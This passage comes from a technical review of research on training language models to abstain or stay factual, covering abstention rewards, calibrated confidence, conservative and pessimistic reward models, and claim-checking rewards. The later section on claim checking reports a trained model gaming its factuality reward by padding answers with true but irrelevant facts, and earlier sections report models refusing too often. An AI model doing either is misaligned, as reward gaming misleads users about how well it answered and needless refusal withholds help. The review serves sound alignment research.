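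Granite's results after the R-Tuning warm-up on the medical questions do not fit these findings. The model abstained on 4–8% of the questions at every value of r from −0.5 to +0.1. At r = +0.1, it should have answered only when it was at least 55% sure, yet it got about half of its answers wrong.

### A blanket policy or a judgement about each question?

Giving every abstention the same reward can teach a model which questions to decline only if the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Otherwise, the only sensible policy is to answer everything when its overall accuracy is above the threshold and nothing when it is below.

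Granite behaved much like this. Without an "I don't know" option it got 47% of the medical questions right, so a blanket policy would answer everything at thresholds of 25% and 37.5% and nothing at 50% and 65%. Granite's actual abstention rates at those four thresholds were 0%, 7%, 78% and 100%. On open maths after the R-Tuning warm-up, about 27% of its answers were right, and abstention rose from 26% to 81% as the threshold rose from 20% to 37.5%.

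Qwen3 abstained selectively rather than following a blanket policy of answering every question or none. It got 67.5% of the questions right, so a blanket policy would have answered everything at all four thresholds. Instead, Qwen3 abstained on 41% of questions at the highest threshold, and 82% of its remaining answers were correct. Abstaining at random would have left its accuracy near 67.5%. The results of Wei and colleagues also count against a blanket policy. With 60% accuracy, such a policy would answer everything at a threshold of 50% and nothing at 75%, but their model abstained on 24% and 34% of questions, respectively.

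A fixed reward can produce these differences because GRPO compares responses to the same question. Suppose r is 0 and the model samples four responses to each of two questions.

| Responses | Rewards | Average | Abstention compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong, one abstention | −1, −1, −1, 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 above |
| Three correct, one abstention | +1, +1, +1, 0 | +0.75 | 0.75 below |

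Training encourages abstention on the first question and discourages it on the second. Abstaining scores above the group average whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which is the 50% threshold applied to one question. If abstention earned −1, it would score the same as a wrong answer, and the first group would provide no signal.

The model still has to apply what it learned to questions outside its training set, which requires some internal sign of what it knows. Retrieved documents make this easier, because the model can check whether they contain the answer. But even without documents, reinforcement learning with r = 0 cut wrong answers by Wei and colleagues' model on CRAG from 44.5% to 16.3%, while correct answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%. On Natural Questions, which the model was not trained on, wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9% and correct ones stayed at about 44%.

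The model trained with the fixed reward also kept answering questions it could answer. On grade-school maths problems it abstained 2.7% of the time and got 84.6% right. A version the same researchers fine-tuned on relabelled questions abstained on 91.3% of these problems, although the original model could solve 83%. In this case the supervised method taught a blanket policy of abstaining.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) makes the reward depend on each answer. The model writes ten answers to a question and marks each one "sure" or "unsure", and a second model groups answers with the same meaning. The first model gets a reward for marking an answer "sure" if at least five answers agree with it, and for marking it "unsure" otherwise. A separate reward for correct answers discourages the model from repeating the same wrong answer.

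They trained on ParaRel and measured reliability with a score out of 100 that combines keeping correct answers with declining unknown questions. For Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning scored higher on ParaRel (79.0 to 74.3), but the new reward scored higher on TriviaQA (70.8 to 49.5). Reinforcement learning with one uncertainty score per question reached 65.0 on TriviaQA, so most of the gain there came with the move to reinforcement learning, and a smaller part with judging each answer individually.

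### Asking one model to use different thresholds

A doctor and a quiz player want different confidence thresholds for answering, but a fixed reward sets only one. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a single model for both, using a rule that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. The prompt states a threshold t. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than t. At t = 0.75, for example, a mistake loses 3 points.

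The researchers drew t at random between 0 and 1 for each training question. The value of t in the prompt had little effect on how often the model, Qwen3-4B, refused. It refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. The size of the penalties at high t may explain this. A wrong answer at t = 0.99 loses 99 points, so for a model that does not use t, the losses on a few such questions outweigh everything it could gain by answering.

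Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found a similar problem in Qwen3-14B with a milder reward rule. A correct answer earned 1 − t and a mistake lost t, where t was the stated threshold. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered 79% of TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong. After the best of four training set-ups, it answered 28% and got 22% of those wrong. But raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of questions it answered by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points in a control whose reward ignored the threshold.

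One reason is that training compares each response's reward with the group average. If all eight sampled responses are answers, raising the threshold t by 0.2 lowers every reward and the average by 0.2, so no response gains or loses relative to the others. The threshold therefore affects training only through groups that contain both answers and abstentions. Each run also used only 504 questions, and results varied between runs.

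Both groups got better results by separating the answer from the decision to show it. Wu, Liu and colleagues had the model state a confidence s with each answer and gave a reward of 2s − s² if the answer was correct and −s² if it was wrong. The average reward, 2sp − s², is highest when s equals the true chance p that the answer is correct. If that chance is 30%, stating 30% gives an average reward of 0.09 and stating 90% gives −0.27. The user can then show only the answers with s above a chosen threshold. When the model can't tell a set of questions apart, the best fixed confidence is its average accuracy on them, so its default is to guess and state a realistic confidence.

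After training on maths, this model gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one 95.5% of the time on one competition set, compared with 87.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the figure was 70%, up from 56% before training. The model got about 6% of these questions right, and its stated confidence was still off by around 46 percentage points on average. The model may have carried over a level of confidence that suited maths problems.

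Terven and colleagues trained a separate copy of their model to estimate the chance that a proposed answer was correct, and showed the answer only if that estimate exceeded the threshold. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, this selector answered 31% of TriviaQA questions and got 14.5% of those wrong. A filter based on the original model's confidence answered 20% and got 23% of those wrong. On Natural Questions, the selector answered 9.5% and got 43% of those wrong, which earned a lower score under the study's scoring rule than answering no questions would have.

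## Reward models and long answers

"I don't know" works as a target for a trivia question, but not for a biography of someone the model knows only a few facts about. To relabel such an example, a developer has to rewrite the target to keep only the facts the model knows. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with Bridget Driscoll, the first recorded pedestrian to die in a collision with a car in Great Britain. A full target includes where she was born, where she lived and how she died, while a shortened one includes only that she died in a motor accident. Relabelling their biography dataset could take 104,539 edits, one for each training example.

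Reinforcement learning avoids this work because it needs only scores, which a reward model can supply. But a reward model also has gaps in its knowledge, so it has a default score for claims it cannot judge.

### The default score

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to predict whether a response to an MMLU or TriviaQA question was correct (reward 1) or incorrect (reward 0). Half of the responses to familiar training questions were correct. For unfamiliar training questions, they used only correct responses to train one reward model and only incorrect responses to train another. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved toward 1 and the second's moved toward 0.

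This fits P_unf, which predicts a default score equal to the share of correct responses among the unfamiliar examples. Ordinary data would give a score between 0 and 1. For example, if 70% of the unfamiliar training claims are true, a reward model should give about 0.7 to any unfamiliar claim, including false ones.

For TriviaQA, the correct responses came from the dataset, while Llama 2 7B or GPT-2, an older and weaker model, wrote the incorrect ones. A reward model might therefore learn to tell them apart by style. But this would also work on unfamiliar questions, so it should have weakened the drift rather than caused it. The MMLU data did not have this problem, because the incorrect responses were randomly chosen wrong letters. The additional tests with Mistral 7B did not include reward models, so the result comes from a single pretrained model.

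### Why overestimates do more harm

For long answers, Kang and colleagues applied their short-answer rewards to each claim, giving +2 if it was true and −3 if it was false. A claim therefore raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. The table shows what happens when a reward model misjudges a claim.

| Chance the claim is true | Real worth | Reward model's estimate | Predicted reward | What training encourages |
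|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2 | 90% | +1.5 | Making the claim |
| 90% | +1.5 | 20% | −2 | Leaving the claim out |

For a single claim, the two errors are about equally harmful. The model loses 2 points by making the doubtful claim and misses 1.5 points by leaving out the sound one. Over a long answer, inventing claims can do more damage because the model can keep adding them, whereas it can leave out only what it knows. If it knows five facts about a person, each 90% likely to be true, leaving them all out loses 7.5 points. Twenty invented claims, each 20% likely to be true, are worth −40, but a reward model that rates each one 90% likely to be true scores them at +30.

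Reinforcement learning makes this worse because when the model produces a kind of claim that the reward model overrates, training makes such claims more common. Kang and colleagues cite similar findings in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed set of past data and overestimated rewards are a common cause of failure.

Underestimates still cause problems. A reward model that gave every claim a low score would train the language model to say nothing, so underestimates should be limited to claims the reward model cannot score reliably.

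### A recipe for a conservative reward model

Kang and colleagues call a reward model *conservative* if it avoids overestimating rewards for unfamiliar inputs. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model to do the task, or prompt it with a few examples.
2. Have it respond to a set of task prompts.
3. Label the responses with true rewards.
4. Train a reward model on these labelled responses, starting from the same pretrained model.

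The method relies on the reward model lacking the same facts as the model that writes the answers. It never identifies unfamiliar examples or changes a label. When the writing model lacks a fact, it has to guess, and most guesses about obscure people are wrong. The reward model lacks the same fact, so the claims it cannot assess mostly have low labels, and it learns to give such claims a low score by default.

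A *standard* reward model, in the paper's terms, learns from responses collected independently of the pretrained model. If a more knowledgeable model wrote them, many of the claims that the reward model cannot judge will be true. Suppose 70% of such claims are true in the stronger model's responses and 15% in the pretrained model's own. Training the reward model on the stronger model's responses then makes the default reward for an unfamiliar claim 5 × 0.7 − 3 = +0.5, which would encourage invented claims. Training it on the pretrained model's own responses makes the default −2.25, which would discourage them.

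The labels won't all be low, since some guesses are easy. A model that guesses "American" for an actor's nationality will often be right. Widely shared false beliefs are a more serious problem for the method. The reward model may score them highly because they are familiar, so a low default score for unfamiliar claims would not help.

### Biographies and plot summaries

The main experiment used biographies and the plots of books and films, with Llama 2 7B as the pretrained model. True rewards came from FActScore, which automatically splits a response into short factual statements using GPT-3.5 and checks each one against retrieved text. FActScore was too slow to score every response during reinforcement learning, so Kang and colleagues used it only to label 10,000 examples per reward model for each task.

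Each reward model split a response into separate facts and predicted whether each fact was true. It combined the predictions into a reward using the +2 and −3 scores. The researchers trained the conservative reward model on responses by Llama 2 7B, and the standard one on responses by GPT-3.5 to the same prompts. They first fine-tuned a model on the datasets' own targets, then continued training it with PPO under each reward model.

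When scoring responses the language model wrote before reinforcement learning, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the rewards for unfamiliar subjects, while the conservative one did not. The preprint gives the average share of true facts after training, but the published version shows this only in plots of true and false facts.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning only | With standard reward model | With conservative reward model |
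|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The two reinforcement-learning models produced about the same number of true facts, so the difference came from false ones. If we treat the averages as shares of all facts, the biographies had about 0.89 false facts per true fact with the standard reward model and 0.56 with the conservative one. For plots, the ratio fell from 0.85 to 0.25.

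In one sample, asked for the premise of *The Whales of August*, the model with supervised fine-tuning alone named a town in Maine, two elderly sisters called Sarah and Susanna, and the actresses who played them, Lillian Gish and Bette Davis. The model trained with the conservative reward model described the film only as "a story about two elderly sisters living together in Maine". This answer left out the incorrect name Susanna (Davis's character is called Libby), but also the correct statement that Gish played Sarah.

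The supervised targets were only the first sentence of each Wikipedia entry, so the answers were fairly short and had few facts to lose. The experiment doesn't show whether a conservative reward model would preserve the true details in a biography of several paragraphs. The researchers used FActScore for both the training labels and the final measurements, and they did not measure how useful the answers were.

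### Low labels or familiar writing?

Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the low labels on unfamiliar examples. But changing the source of the responses also changed how closely they resembled the responses the reward model would later score. Llama 2 7B's samples closely resemble those of the model being trained in wording, choice of details and typical mistakes, while GPT-3.5's probably differ in all three. A reward model trained on Llama 2 7B's samples might therefore be more accurate regardless of the score it defaults to on unfamiliar examples.

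There is good reason to expect such an effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can predict its training labels well and still fail on the responses that optimisation produces. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that repeatedly adapting a reward model to the latest responses sped up PPO training.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama tested a related correction in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They retrained the reward model with more weight on old examples that the current language model was more likely to produce, without collecting new responses or labels. In a summarisation task with a one-billion-weight model, a larger reward model preferred 73.6% of the summaries to the reference with this correction, compared with 62.9% with ordinary PPO.

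Part of that gain came from changing the reference point of a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. In a single-run comparison, ordinary PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only this change scored 67.5%, and the full method, which also retrained the reward model, scored 71.7%. Retraining therefore accounts for about a third of the gain in that comparison.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Results dropped significantly when the reward model started from a different base model than the language model did, or was trained on different prompts. Kang and colleagues kept both the same, so neither mismatch can explain their result, though the writer of the responses might.

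The exam and trivia experiments support the explanation based on labels, because the default score moved as predicted when the researchers changed the labels on unfamiliar examples. But they did not use those reward models for reinforcement learning, so although they also showed that a conservative reward model gives better results, they did not isolate the link between the default score and those results.

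A better control would vary the writer and the labels separately. The labels should stay true, so researchers would have to select claims rather than relabel them:

| Writer of the responses | Unfamiliar claims kept | Predicted default score | Resembles the model's own writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Only false ones | Low | Yes |
| Llama 2 7B | Only true ones | High | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | Only false ones | Low | No |
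| GPT-3.5 | Only true ones | High | No |

All four datasets would need the same number of examples and a similar mix of familiar claims. If the labels matter more, both reward models with low defaults should lead to fewer false facts, regardless of where the responses came from. If resemblance matters more, both reward models trained on Llama 2 7B's responses should do better. Labels and resemblance could also both contribute.

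The researchers would have to match the types of claim across the datasets, because Llama 2 7B's true claims about unfamiliar people will often be lucky guesses about easy details such as nationality. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

### Making a reward model pessimistic directly

Researchers have also tried to prevent overestimates without changing who writes the training responses. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences between summaries. For each prompt, they sample 64 responses and select the one the reward model scores highest. They then train the reward model further to lower the scores of these selected responses relative to ordinary ones while still predicting the human preferences, so a response can keep a high score only if the preference data supports it.

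They used each reward model in PPO, with and without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows how often a judge model chose the resulting summaries over human ones.

| Reward model | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Optimising against the ordinary reward model failed badly without the penalty, but using the pessimistic reward model prevented this. When the penalty was applied, the ordinary reward model did slightly better than the pessimistic one. The penalty and the pessimism therefore seem to prevent the same failure, and using both can be too cautious.

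The long-answer experiments by Kang and colleagues used a similar penalty for moving away from the starting model, yet the conservative reward model still did much better. This makes sense if the penalty helps only where the reward model is already accurate. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's responses may misjudge the starting model's writing, in which case staying close to that model would help little.

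The study by Xu and colleagues supports the claim that overestimates are harmful, but it does not settle the question about labels and writing. Although both reward models used the same preference data, the pessimistic one received extra training on new samples from the language model. The study also measured summary quality rather than facts missing from a model's knowledge.

Another approach uses the reward model's uncertainty. An ordinary reward model outputs one number, which doesn't show how unsure it is. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose that it should output a distribution over possible rewards. The pessimistic score is then

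r̃ = −β ln E[e^(−r/β)]

where E is the average over that distribution. When β is very large, r̃ is close to the ordinary average reward. As β falls, bad outcomes count for more.

With the +2 and −3 rewards, this formula gives a claim a positive score if its estimated chance of being true is above 60% when β is very large, 71% when β is 5, and 96% when β is 1. Pessimism therefore raises the threshold for making a claim.

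The formula still depends on the reward model's estimate. The doubtful claim from earlier, which the reward model rated 90% likely, scores +1.2 at β = 5 and −0.8 at β = 1. If the reward model rated it 99% likely, it would score +1.1 even at β = 1. The formula penalizes only the uncertainty in the estimate, so it can't correct a default that is both high and confident. Training the reward model with low labels on unfamiliar examples is meant to change that default.

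### Checking claims during training

When reliable sources are available, developers can now check facts directly instead of relying on a reward model's memory. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore, which extracts claims from a response and checks them against web search results. They cut its time per response from about two minutes to under five seconds, using eight copies of a 70-billion-weight model on 32 graphics processors. This weakens the practical case for a learned reward model, at least for developers with that much hardware.

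The basic reward was F/(T + 1), where T is the number of claims in the response and F is the number that the search results support. The reward could also include a term for detail, which grows with F, and a term for relevance, which adds a bonus if a judge model rates the response above the original model's. The table shows averages over six sets of questions for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training reward | Supported share | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original model |
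|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The most accurate and detailed model was the least preferred, because it added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

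That reply is a new kind of default answer. When the model runs out of facts, it moves to a related subject it can describe accurately, instead of inventing facts or stopping. The reward encourages this, because one true claim about Wildes scores 1/2, but adding 20 true claims about immigration law raises the score to 21/22, or about 0.95. The +2 and −3 rewards that Kang and colleagues used have the same weakness, since 20 irrelevant true facts would earn 40 points.

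A fixed penalty for each claim discourages claims that are too doubtful, but still rewards true claims about the wrong subject. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives each claim a reward of z − ε, where z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, and ε is the penalty. Kang and colleagues' rewards of +2 for a correct claim and −3 for an incorrect one have the same form, because they equal 5(z − 0.6). Since neither reward depends on relevance, a separate check of relevance or quality is useful. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, combines its factual reward with a general preference score and a penalty for length.

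The size of these improvements may depend heavily on the amount of training. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran an online method with the same accuracy formula and a relevance term, but for fewer steps (400). The supported share rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on a set of general factual requests, roughly a tenth of the published gains, and the answers became less detailed.

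*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used an all-or-nothing reward. A response earns 1 if a checker finds no conflict with retrieved documents and 0 if it finds any. A response with ten independent claims, each 90% likely to pass, has a 35% chance of earning the reward. With three such claims, the chance is 73%. The reward alone therefore favours saying as little as possible, and only the penalty for moving away from the original model preserves detail. When the researchers made this penalty too weak, the model produced short, uninformative answers.

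With a suitable penalty, most of the claims the method removed were false. The average biography by Qwen3-8B went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The average share of false claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, compared with 51.7% for a reward based on VeriScore. On a test of general helpfulness, the all-or-nothing reward lowered the model's score only from 54.7 to 53.9, while the VeriScore reward lowered it to 42.2.

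A checker with access to documents still needs a default score for claims that the documents do not cover. VeriScore counts only supported claims as correct, so its default is low. The all-or-nothing checker looks only for contradictions, so its default is high, and an invented detail about an obscure person can pass if no document mentions it. By the argument about overestimates, this should encourage invention, yet training with it produced the more accurate biographies. One possible reason is that Chen, Asai and colleagues dropped training prompts with fewer than three retrieved documents, which would have removed many of the cases where the checker had nothing to compare a claim with. Another is that a single contradiction loses the whole reward, so a response full of guesses is unlikely to pass even if the documents cover only some of the guesses.
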